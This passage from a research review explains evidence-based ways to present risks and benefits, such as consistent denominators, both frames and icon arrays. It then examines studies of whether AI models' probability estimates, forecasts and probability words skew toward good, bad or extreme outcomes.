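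They also advise using the same denominator throughout and never writing "1 in 25" beside "1 in 50", where the larger number means the smaller risk. "4 in 100" and "2 in 100" are much easier to compare. There is strong evidence that people find the "1 in X" format harder to understand and that it makes risks seem higher. In a national survey, a quarter of Americans could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk.

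No advisor can follow this advice perfectly. NICE gives most outcomes per 100 people but switches to 10,000 for severe muscle damage, because 0.03 people in 100 is hard to picture. The fact box also covers different periods for different outcomes, because clinical trials rarely last ten years. If statins keep causing diabetes after the studies end, comparing 4 people helped over ten years with 1 harmed over five makes the drug look better than it is. The next best option is to print each period beside its number.

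### Numbers alongside words

Drug leaflets often describe side effects as "common" or "rare." In 1998 the European Commission defined "common" as 1% to 10% and "rare" as 0.01% to 0.1%. Büchter and colleagues combined ten randomized trials that compared these words with numbers. People who read "common" estimated the risk at about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number. For "rare" the gap was 10 points, about 100 times the highest risk the word officially covers. People who read words were also less willing to take the medicine.

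Numbers only partly solved the problem. Between 9% and 50% of the people who read a number repeated it correctly when asked for their own estimate, and many guessed too high. All ten trials dealt with side effects, so it is unclear whether people overestimate benefits described in words as much. If they don't, an AI model that describes both benefits and side effects in words will make treatments look worse than they are.

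Trevena and colleagues also cite trials in which decision aids with numbers made people 1.7 times as likely to understand the risks accurately. Adding a word such as "common" to the number may weaken the effect, according to an exploratory analysis of one trial by Büchter and colleagues. This is weak evidence against combining them, but it is a reason to put the number first and not use the word without a number.

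### Both frames and stated uncertainty

The usual remedy for gain-loss framing is to give both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't. Guidance listed by PIF, the UK's Patient Information Forum, uses the example of a treatment that succeeds for 97 of 100 patients and fails for 3. At every level of risk, NICE states how many people will get heart disease or have a stroke and how many will not. Framing effects vary from one medical situation to another, but adding the second number takes only a few words.

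Advisors also need to convey two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, since nobody knows which 4 of the 100 people a statin will help. NICE explains this by asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures for themselves. The other is not knowing the odds, as with headaches and constipation.

In the few studies that Trevena and colleagues found, giving a range around a probability hardly changed how large people thought the risk was, but it made them more worried. Nobody had tested the effect on real medical decisions. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) report that the latest IPDAS vote moved the criterion on uncertainty around probabilities down to the group of criteria that improve a decision aid but are not required.

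Honesty is a better reason to state uncertainty, as long as the advisor does so equally for good and bad outcomes. Brown and de Barra note that public health websites qualify harms more often than benefits. For example, "Statins prevent heart attacks but may cause muscle pain" makes the benefit sound certain and the harm doubtful. In fact, statins prevent heart disease or stroke in 4 of 100 people and cause muscle pain in 2.

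### Icon arrays

An icon array is a picture of, say, 100 small figures, each colored according to what happens to that person. Each outcome takes up a share of the picture equal to its probability. In NICE's example, the 90 people who would have stayed well anyway take up 90% of the picture. Matching space to probability would be impractical in prose, because it could take 90 sentences to cover those 90 people.

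Icon arrays can also counteract the effect of vivid stories. Trevena and colleagues describe a study in which 58% of people chose bypass surgery, the more effective but riskier option, when they read no patient stories. Only 37% chose it even when the mix of good and bad stories matched the odds, and 34% when it did not. In another study, stories had no significant effect on treatment decisions once people saw the statistics as icon arrays and took a quiz on them. In further work, researchers attributed this to the icon arrays.

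A graphic showing a risk should include the whole group, not just the people affected. For risks below 1%, people became more averse to the risk when the graphic showed only those affected than when it showed everyone. Figures of the same color are easier to count when they are grouped together than when they are scattered. However, people who have trouble reading graphs may do better with plain numbers.

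### How often professional material falls short

In *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, Vromans, Tenfelde and colleagues (2019) checked 21 decision aids for women with early breast cancer and judged 19 of them unbalanced. Nine gave more space to one treatment. Twelve listed more advantages for one treatment than another, and 17 listed more disadvantages for one than another. Of the 16 aids with statistics, only five displayed them similarly for each treatment.

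The 90% figure probably overstates the problem. If one operation has more side effects than another, its list of disadvantages should be longer, and forcing the lists to match would be false balance. IPDAS wording quoted in *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* instead requires equal detail, such as similar fonts, order and statistics. The definition of balance in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) also allows for unequal lists, since the aid should help people "focus attention on important elements."

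The inconsistent statistics are harder to excuse. Only 29% of the breast cancer aids used a consistent denominator, and 43% stated the time period.

Ordinary health websites do worse. Zacher, Lauberger and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the quality of information on osteoporosis*, scored 146 English and German websites on the disease against a checklist for evidence-based information. The average score was about 15% for pages on diagnosis and 17% for pages on treatment or prevention. No website presented benefits adequately, one presented harms adequately, and none used both frames. The main fault was missing information rather than charged wording, as the sites scored almost 90% for neutral language and very few told patients' stories.

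The test was strict because a website could pass on benefits or harms only if it gave numbers or explained the uncertainty for every outcome it mentioned that matters to patients. The researchers found the sites through searches in 2021, so some may have improved since. An earlier study of websites about one class of osteoporosis drugs used a less strict test, but only about 2% of the sites gave any benefit as a number out of a total, and about 3% gave any side effect that way. In Norway, 1,948 pieces of health information on many subjects scored an average of 22% on the same checklist that Zacher and colleagues used.

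### When less information works better

Adding every recommended number can make an answer worse. Sixteen of the 21 breast cancer aids were more than ten pages long. PIF also summarizes a 2010 paper in which Brian Zikmund-Fisher, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel found that leaving out redundant statistics on deaths can communicate risk effectively, particularly in pictures.

This finding seems to contradict the advice to give both frames, because the number who die is redundant once the reader knows how many survive. An icon array largely removes the conflict, since it shows both groups without a second set of figures. The finding does not justify leaving out the null outcome, however. A reader told that 97 of 100 patients survive can work out that 3 die, but a reader told only that a statin helps 4 in 100 cannot tell how many of the other 96 would have stayed well without it and how many fall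 ill despite taking it.

Some patients don't want probabilities. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* describes an aid for people with a genetic predisposition to cancer. Its main part is a table of what each choice would involve, and the probabilities are optional. An AI advisor can similarly give a short answer that covers every outcome and offer the detailed figures on request.

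### Do better formats change what people do?

Good evidence supports decision aids as a whole. Stacey and Volk cite a review of 105 randomized trials in which patients who used them knew more, had more realistic expectations and took a more active part in decisions. Patients who knew about alternatives to surgery also had fewer hysterectomies and slipped-disc operations. These results don't show which part of an aid made the difference, and telling patients about a new option is a bigger change than reformatting a number.

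The evidence that formats alone change behavior is weak. In nearly all of the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, people imagined being prescribed a drug and answered questions immediately, and none of the researchers followed up later. In *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, Coyle, Gillies and van der Graaf (2020) found seven studies of how to explain risks to people deciding whether to join a medical trial. All seven used hypothetical trials, and the results conflicted on which format was best and whether format affected people's willingness to take part. An advisor who follows these practices can expect people to understand the odds better, but not necessarily to choose differently.

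### Informing and persuading

The goal may not be to change people's choices. Abhyankar and colleagues distinguish between helping people make an informed decision and encouraging them to accept a treatment or test that has large benefits and low risks. They suggest calling material that encourages acceptance a "health promotion tool" so that nobody mistakes it for a decision aid.

The boundary is harder to draw when a patient already has a mistaken belief. Some researchers think a decision aid may then lean the other way, for example by putting a neglected option first, to give the patient a balanced view. Others would keep the main information neutral and correct misconceptions in a separate section. The second approach seems safer for an advisor with little information about the person's beliefs, because leaning against a mistaken belief the person doesn't hold would bias their view.

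Brown and de Barra show how easily persuasion can be mistaken for information. A UK health service page said that breast screening saves about 1,300 lives a year, without saying how many women have to attend. Another said that exercise can lower the risk of early death by "up to 30%", which gives the most favorable figure instead of a typical one. Brown and de Barra use the term "outcome swamping" for the Mayo Clinic's page on obesity, which listed 13 kinds of cancer along with heart disease, depression, shame and lower achievement at work, but gave no probability for any of them.

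They argue that these practices share features with deception and manipulation, and they leave open whether public health aims can justify them. Those aims are a weaker justification when an AI advisor is answering one person's question about a statin. That person wants to know what the drug is likely to do for them, and they can't learn that from a campaign's success in getting more people to take it.

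## Do AI models' probability estimates favor good, bad or extreme outcomes?

NICE can tell patients how many people a statin helps because researchers have run large trials. There is no such trial for one person's decision to open a shop, so an AI advisor often has to estimate the odds itself. If its estimates favor good, bad or extreme outcomes, the reader will get skewed odds even if the layout is balanced. Some researchers have tested for this by checking whether a model's estimates agree with each other, and others by comparing its forecasts with what happened.

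### Asking about success and failure separately

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) uses 60 short scenarios, ten each about everyday life, studies, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. The scenarios contain no statistics, so the model has to use judgment. In one, a neighborhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The researchers asked each model how likely the online channel was to become profitable and, in a separate query, how likely it was not to.

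One of the two things must happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama measure the mismatch with a score they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model puts success at 60% and failure at 50%, its Skew is 60 − (100 − 50) = +10. The researchers interpret a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. They asked 16 models each question five to ten times, left out answers of exactly 50, and averaged the rest.

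| Model | Developer | Average Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
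| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

By this measure, 14 models give optimistic estimates and only two, Anthropic's larger models, give pessimistic ones. The choice of model accounted for about 35% of the variation in Skew, and the subject area for less than 4%. When the researchers tested 17 models in six languages, scores varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. Making the scenario about "you" or "a close friend" instead of "a person" changed the scores of the two models they checked by less than 2 points.

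They also included 15 questions that stated the odds, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the number and the Skew disappeared. An advisor that can look up a real success rate may therefore avoid the problem, although finding the right rate for someone's case is much harder than copying one from the question.

### What a positive Skew can mean

Without the brackets, the formula is simpler:

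Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure are now interchangeable in the score, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change it. A model that gave every new business an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, or the reverse, would have a Skew of zero, however many of those businesses failed.

Cho and Koshiyama's own examples show that their labels can be odd. Their abstract describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This forecast has a Skew of −15, which makes it pessimistic, though most people would call it hopeful. In a real answer, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, and the researchers call this pair pessimistic too.

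Skew can detect one narrow kind of optimism, in which a model raises its estimate when the question is about success but doesn't lower it correspondingly when the question is about failure. But a model that overstates the chance of whatever it is asked about would get the same score. Separate averages for success and failure help distinguish the two. Cho and Koshiyama report these averages for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column below is the success average minus the failure average.

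| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five supposed optimists gave failure a higher probability than success. Estimates from Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 leaned further toward failure than those from Sonnet 4.6, the supposed pessimist.

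Cho and Koshiyama concede part of this. They write that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both estimates rather than from optimism, and that Sonnet underestimates opportunities but estimates failure almost accurately. "Accurate" here means close to 50%, but nobody knows the true odds in an invented scenario. If 60% of such ventures would really fail, Sonnet's average failure estimate of 48.9% is too optimistic.

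Another way to separate optimism from overstatement is to ask about things that are neither good nor bad. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels each. Many of the items were pairs of sentences, labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On average, Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" added up to about 105%. When asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 114%.

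The researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. When it wrote out its probabilities, as the models in OptimismBench did, its pairs averaged about 105%. When the researchers instead calculated the probability that its next word would be "yes", the pairs averaged 74%. The same model can therefore err in either direction depending on the method, without being optimistic or pessimistic.

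Results from tests of yes-or-no answers are also mixed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tried nearly 38,000 variations of questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun found models leaned toward "no" in English. In that paper's own tests, some models had a strong bias toward "yes" and others had a strong bias toward "no." If each model has its own tendency to agree or disagree, that could produce positive and negative Skew that doesn't reflect any view of the future.

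OptimismBench probably measures mainly such habits, with some unknown contribution from optimism. Its results are still useful because they show that a model's estimate can rise or fall by several points depending on which outcome the user asks about. A person who asks GPT-5.4-mini only "How likely am I to succeed?" will get a more favorable estimate than one who asks only "How likely am I to fail?"

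The paired questions also have no separate category for a null outcome. If the clothing store's online channel breaks even, it counts as "not profitable", just as it would if it bankrupted the owner. In the earlier example of a new business with five equally likely results, a model could correctly put the chance of a profit at 40% and the chance of no profit at 60%. Its Skew would be zero, even though it had never estimated the chance of breaking even.

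### Training, warnings and other kinds of question

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only from raw text, into a helpful and safe assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the chat versions that developers made from them, and found that the effect of post-training on skew depended on the model family. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, but rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. It rose by 53.5 points in the one pair from Google's Gemma family and fell by 2.8 points in the one pair from Mistral.

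Post-training reduced bias in only three of the five Qwen models, although the paper's summary says that it "compresses bias" in them. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to almost zero, but Qwen3-4B went from +0.4 to −15.5 and Qwen3-1.7B from −12.4 to −21.4. Base models also often failed to answer in the required format, so the researchers could use only about 60% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models and 11% of those from the Mistral one. The comparison is good evidence that post-training changes how a model's estimates fit together. For the same reasons that apply to the main results, it doesn't show that post-training makes models optimistic or pessimistic.

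Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate positive outcomes and underestimate negative ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they count as removing about a third of its Skew of +10. That fraction is right if the average covers only the questions about success and the estimates of failure stayed the same. If the average covers both kinds of question, the Skew fell by about 7 points.

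A more serious problem is that a test using Skew can't establish whether the warning made GPT-5.4 less optimistic. A model that followed the warning exactly might lower its estimates of success by 5 points and raise its estimates of failure by 5, which would leave its Skew unchanged.

In an appendix, Cho and Koshiyama apply the same formula to two other tasks, with seven models and ten scenarios. In one task, the models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). Six models had a negative Skew, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, and Mistral Large had a Skew of +5.5. Cho and Koshiyama call the negative Skew a bias toward caution.

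However, a cautious model would give acting a low rating and not acting a high one, and the two could add up to 100. Llama's two ratings added up to only about 30, so on average it advised against both options. That can be reasonable because the options aren't exact opposites. For example, if a city council can either approve a bike-lane plan "in its current form" or set it aside for further study, someone who wants small changes made right away might reject both.

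The other task is closest to emphasis share because it concerns how much attention a model gives to opportunities and risks. All seven models had a positive Skew, from +16.2 to +42.3, and the researchers conclude that models rate opportunities as more significant than risks. But the two ratings don't have to add up to 100, since a choice can involve both a big opportunity and a big risk. A model that rated opportunities at 60 and risks at 80 would have a Skew of +40 even though it rated risks as more significant.

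The paper also describes this task in two incompatible ways. In the main text, models rate the significance of opportunities and risks from 0 to 100, but in the printed instructions they list the three most important factors and mark each as favoring a positive or negative outcome. Counting the positive and negative factors would measure balance better than the Skew scores do.

### Scoring a forecast against what happened

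Comparing estimates with each other can show that they are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. To find that out, researchers need forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known, and a fair way to score those forecasts.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating their true beliefs.

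To see why, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The average score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes a business has a 20% chance of thriving can expect a score of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Without the squaring, the expected score would be 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p, which is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster would do best by calling an unlikely outcome impossible.

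Many questions have a number as their answer, such as how much a house will be worth in three years. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to these questions. Suppose two forecasters each see a 50% chance of 100 measles cases next month. The first puts the remaining 50% on 200 cases, and the second puts it on 1,000. There turn out to be 100 cases.

The CRPS adds up a forecaster's Brier scores for every possible threshold. One threshold is whether the total will be at or below 150 cases. Both forecasters gave this a 50% chance and it happened, so each gets a Brier score of 0.25, as they do for every threshold between 100 and 200. Below 100, both score zero. Above 200, the more moderate forecaster was certain that the total would be lower and scores zero, while the other keeps scoring 0.25 up to 1,000. The sums are 0.25 × 100 = 25 for the moderate forecaster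 and 0.25 × 900 = 225 for the other.

In symbols, if F(z) is the stated probability that the result will be at most z, and y is the actual result,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule too. Unlike a single Brier score at 150 cases, which rates the two forecasters as equally good, it also counts how far-fetched the extreme outcomes in a forecast are.

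### When growth seems unstoppable

This difference mattered a great deal in a test of 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models a series of past values and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a forecast. A 90th percentile of 500 cases means a 90% chance that the number will be 500 or lower.

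One experiment simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow faster and faster until a public health measure brings them down. The models were given 60 days of rising numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse because their higher estimates followed the growth upward, while their lowest ones stayed about where weaker models put them. Once the epidemic had peaked and declined, their 90th percentile estimates were far above the real number.

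The researchers compared each model's forecasts with its standing on an index of general capability. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better according to the CRPS, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Steady growth, then a temporary drop | +0.61 |
| Steady growth, then a permanent drop | +0.70 |
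| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices during 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| US flu cases in recent seasons | +0.14 |

The steady-growth series, which served as controls, also contained drops, but more capable models handled them better, so a sudden drop alone doesn't cause the problem. The problem requires accelerating growth that breaks off. Flu served as a check on whether the problem occurs with diseases in general. Flu outbreaks grow less explosively, and the correlation for flu was indistinguishable from zero.

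Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trend had broken, so those results show that the error can occur with real data but not how often it occurs. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962, including mild ones.

When the researchers named the country and start date of each COVID-19 series, more capable models again forecast better than less capable ones. Naming the country and period did not improve forecasts of hyperinflation, even though models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. In one forecast for Brazil, Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

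In the measles forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, the number of cases stayed below the models' 90th percentile only 21% of the time on average, instead of the correct 90%, so most of these upper estimates were too low. More capable models came closer to 90%, so they are not simply too extreme. Their CRPS was still worse because some of their overestimates were enormous. Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse score to ordinary outcomes being more common than outcomes in the upper tail, but that is hard to reconcile with the 21% figure.

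Whether capability helps therefore depends on the question. The researchers also used a strategy game, in which they scored the same forecasts in two ways for quantities that often fall, such as a nation's treasury. The correlation with capability was +0.50 for the Brier score at a single threshold and −0.51 for the CRPS. A model can be right about whether an investment will gain value but wildly wrong about how much it might gain, and someone who asks for a best case needs both estimates to be reasonable.

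These errors lean toward continued growth, whether that growth is good or bad. More capable models overestimated both measles cases, where an increase is bad, and house prices, where an increase is good for owners.

To find out whether size or post-training was responsible, the researchers compared the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, each before and after post-training. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 steadily growing series. At 210 days, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never did so in the steadily growing series. Size also increased the error, since the larger model did worse than the smaller one even before post-training.

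For the smaller model, the effect was more moderate on the typical epidemic. Its median error grew by only 19% after post-training, while the larger model's grew by a factor of about 34. All four versions received only lists of numbers, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. This is an unusual task for a model trained to chat, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary questions. The experiment also could not separate the effects of the several steps in post-training.

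### Mistaking the extreme version for the whole event

*Agents sometimes catastrophize*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a different problem with extremes in three forecasts of political events. The forecasts came from agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which search for information and read web pages before answering. In each case, the agent considered a dramatic version of the event, explained convincingly why that version was unlikely, and then gave the whole event the same low probability.

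In October 2025, FutureSearch asked an AI agent whether the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. The agent estimated a 15% chance, citing Venezuela's air defenses, opposition in the region and in Congress, and troop levels too low for a full-scale invasion. These are good reasons to doubt a major attack, but most have little to do with a small one. On December 24, a CIA drone hit an empty dock, so the correct answer was yes.

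Another question was whether international nuclear inspectors would inspect any site in Iran other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. The agent estimated a 7% chance because Iran had suspended cooperation and the diplomatic conflict was getting worse. But the conflict centered on bombed enrichment sites, and the question also covered about 13 facilities that had not been bombed. Inspectors had been quietly visiting some of those since August.

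The agent gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct negotiations by the end of the year, taking this to mean formal peace talks between countries without diplomatic relations. Instead, civilian representatives of both governments sat at the same table in a meeting chaired by the United States at a UN peacekeeping base.

The chance of an event is the sum of the chances of all its separate versions, so it can't be lower than the chance of the mildest one. If a large attack has a 2% chance and a limited strike a 13% chance, the chance of some attack is 15%. An advisor that makes the same error might answer "Could I lose money on this business?" as if it meant "Could I lose everything?" In the example with five equally likely results, it would say 20%, which is the chance of ruin. The correct answer is 40%, because a small loss also has a 20% chance.

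"Catastrophizing" is a slightly misleading name for this, because thinking about the extreme version made the agent's estimate too low, and two of the three events were welcome. The agent also didn't always overlook the milder version. It had read about American efforts to bring Israel and Lebanon together but dismissed them because one attempt had failed.

Checking whether the probabilities add up would not catch every such mistake. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that estimates an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These numbers break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade one of those countries, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria, an unlikely target.

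### How often does this happen?

The three cases are selected examples, and FutureSearch acknowledges that hindsight makes such errors look more obvious than they were. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 7% chance, about seven will happen, and the forecasts for those seven will look like blunders afterward.

The underlying study, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. The agents could search only web pages saved beforehand, so they could not look up the answers. Of the four leading agents, Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better), against 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.151 for GPT-5.4 and 0.165 for Grok 4.20.

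Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the Opus agent's weakest forecasts. Some had the worst scores, and others trailed a more accurate forecaster, built by the researchers, by the most. Using that forecaster reduces the problem of hindsight, since it did not know the results either. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts, and the researchers kept only errors that the agent repeated in a second run.

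The experts describe five kinds of error, one of which is judging the whole event by its most extreme version, but they don't count each kind separately. Even if this error explained all 24 cases, that would be 18% of the forecasts examined and under 2% of all the questions. The true rate could be higher, because the experts looked only at forecasts that had gone badly. If an agent gives a 3% chance to an event whose real chance is 15%, the event usually doesn't happen and the forecast looks excellent despite the error.

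Other errors made estimates too high. The same agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would start a new national strike, after a union leader promised that the next stage would be "total." The more accurate forecaster gave 30%, and no such strike happened. FutureSearch also reports that Opus 4.6 agents overestimate how often history repeats itself, which could make their estimates too low for a dramatic break with the past or too high for a familiar crisis.

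These errors may largely cancel out on average. Liptay and colleagues attribute only 0.005 of the Opus agent's Brier score to poor calibration, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The agent is therefore unlikely to lean strongly toward "yes" or "no" overall on these questions. Most of them concern politics, policy and the economy, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent is too hopeful about someone's career.

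Newer models forecast better overall. Between June and August 2026, FutureSearch tested agents on 2,386 further questions, 371 of which asked for a number. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, compared with 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.135 for GPT-6 Astra (lower is better). Opus 5 also had the best score of any single model on the questions that asked for a number, which FutureSearch scored with a measure similar to the CRPS. More capable models are therefore not worse at forecasting numbers in general, although FutureSearch does not report separate results for series with runaway growth.

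Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open models on 287 questions set on July 1, 2026. They traced failures to agents relying on unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that proved wrong, or applying good evidence to the wrong case. They did not list the extreme-version error, but they were not specifically looking for it. Neither they nor FutureSearch counted how often newer models make it.

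## Does the wording of AI-written text exaggerate outcomes?

An AI advisor can estimate the odds well and still exaggerate an outcome through its wording. "You could well lose money" and "you might lose money" can both describe a 40% chance, but the first makes a loss sound more likely. When an advisor summarizes what it has read, it can also make an outcome seem bigger or more certain by keeping the dramatic details and dropping the qualifications.

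### Choosing a word for a probability

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models choose words that match a known probability. A simulated forecasting program produced 100 estimates scattered around a value between 5% and 95%. Each model read the estimates and picked one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain." The forecasts concerned floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, bets, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights.

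The researchers ran each case ten times and calculated two scores from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of pairs of repeated answers that match. Their calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger terms for higher probabilities, with a deduction for terms it never uses. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
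|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that language models are "generally consistent but miscalibrated." This fits small models much better than the ones behind popular chatbots, because six of the nine models tested have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4, the one large commercial model, did almost perfectly.

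A low calibration score can also mean that a model uses few terms rather than wrong ones. A model that used only "likely" and "unlikely", and sorted every case correctly, could score at most log 2 / log 7, or 0.36. The score also doesn't measure whether the terms match what readers take them to mean. Calling a 35% chance "likely" doesn't in itself lower the score, as long as the model keeps its stronger terms for higher chances.

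The researchers compared each term the models chose with its published probability range. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, with almost no lean in either direction. Most of the other models' choices were off by 24 to 41 points, which is like describing a 30% chance with a term that means 54% to 71%. On average, all nine models leaned toward overstating the likelihood. The forecasts included winning bets and northern lights as well as floods and cancer, so this lean doesn't show a bias toward bad news.

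High stakes had no consistent effect on the calibration scores. However, exaggeration might not show up in these scores, because they depend mainly on the order of the terms. A model could describe every flood with a term one step stronger than the one it uses for an equally likely sighting of the northern lights, and still score almost the same on both. This concern applies less to GPT-5.4, which matched each probability with a single term and changed little from one subject to another.

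The models did much worse at describing how firm a forecast was. They mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain," whether the estimates were tightly bunched or widely scattered. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on this task, or 0.57 when the researchers used a different measure of spread. Giving the models the key figures outright didn't help any of them, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the words, not reading the data.

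### What models mean by "unlikely" and "possible"

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, 11 of them from OpenAI, what probability each of 11 expressions represents, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible," "even chance" and "certain." Their numbers for the other expressions were somewhat higher. For "likely" and "unlikely," the difference averaged about 5 percentage points.

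A model that attaches higher numbers to probability words than its readers do will understate chances when it writes, rather than exaggerate them. For example, suppose a model interprets "unlikely" as 20% and a reader interprets it as 15%. If the model writes "unlikely" for a 20% chance, the reader will think the event is less probable than the model's estimate.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found the opposite tendency, but mostly in smaller models. A model that translates words into numbers sensibly may still translate numbers into words badly. Petridis and colleagues tested this by having models turn a number into a word and later turn the word back into a number. Most models did so coherently, though a few did no better than chance. In both experiments, the larger models appeared to be off by a few points, which is much less than individual readers differ from one another.

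"Possible" is the main exception. The models' average was about 51%, compared with about 37% for people, whose readings tend to be near either zero or 50%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found a similar gap with a different method. They collected models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and medicine, and estimated the probability each expression conveyed from how often the answers containing it were correct. Models often attached much less doubt to "possible" than people do. The experiment was about models' confidence in their own answers, not the chance that something will happen to the user, but it is another reason not to write "it's possible that you'll lose your savings" without a number.

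### Which details survive a retelling

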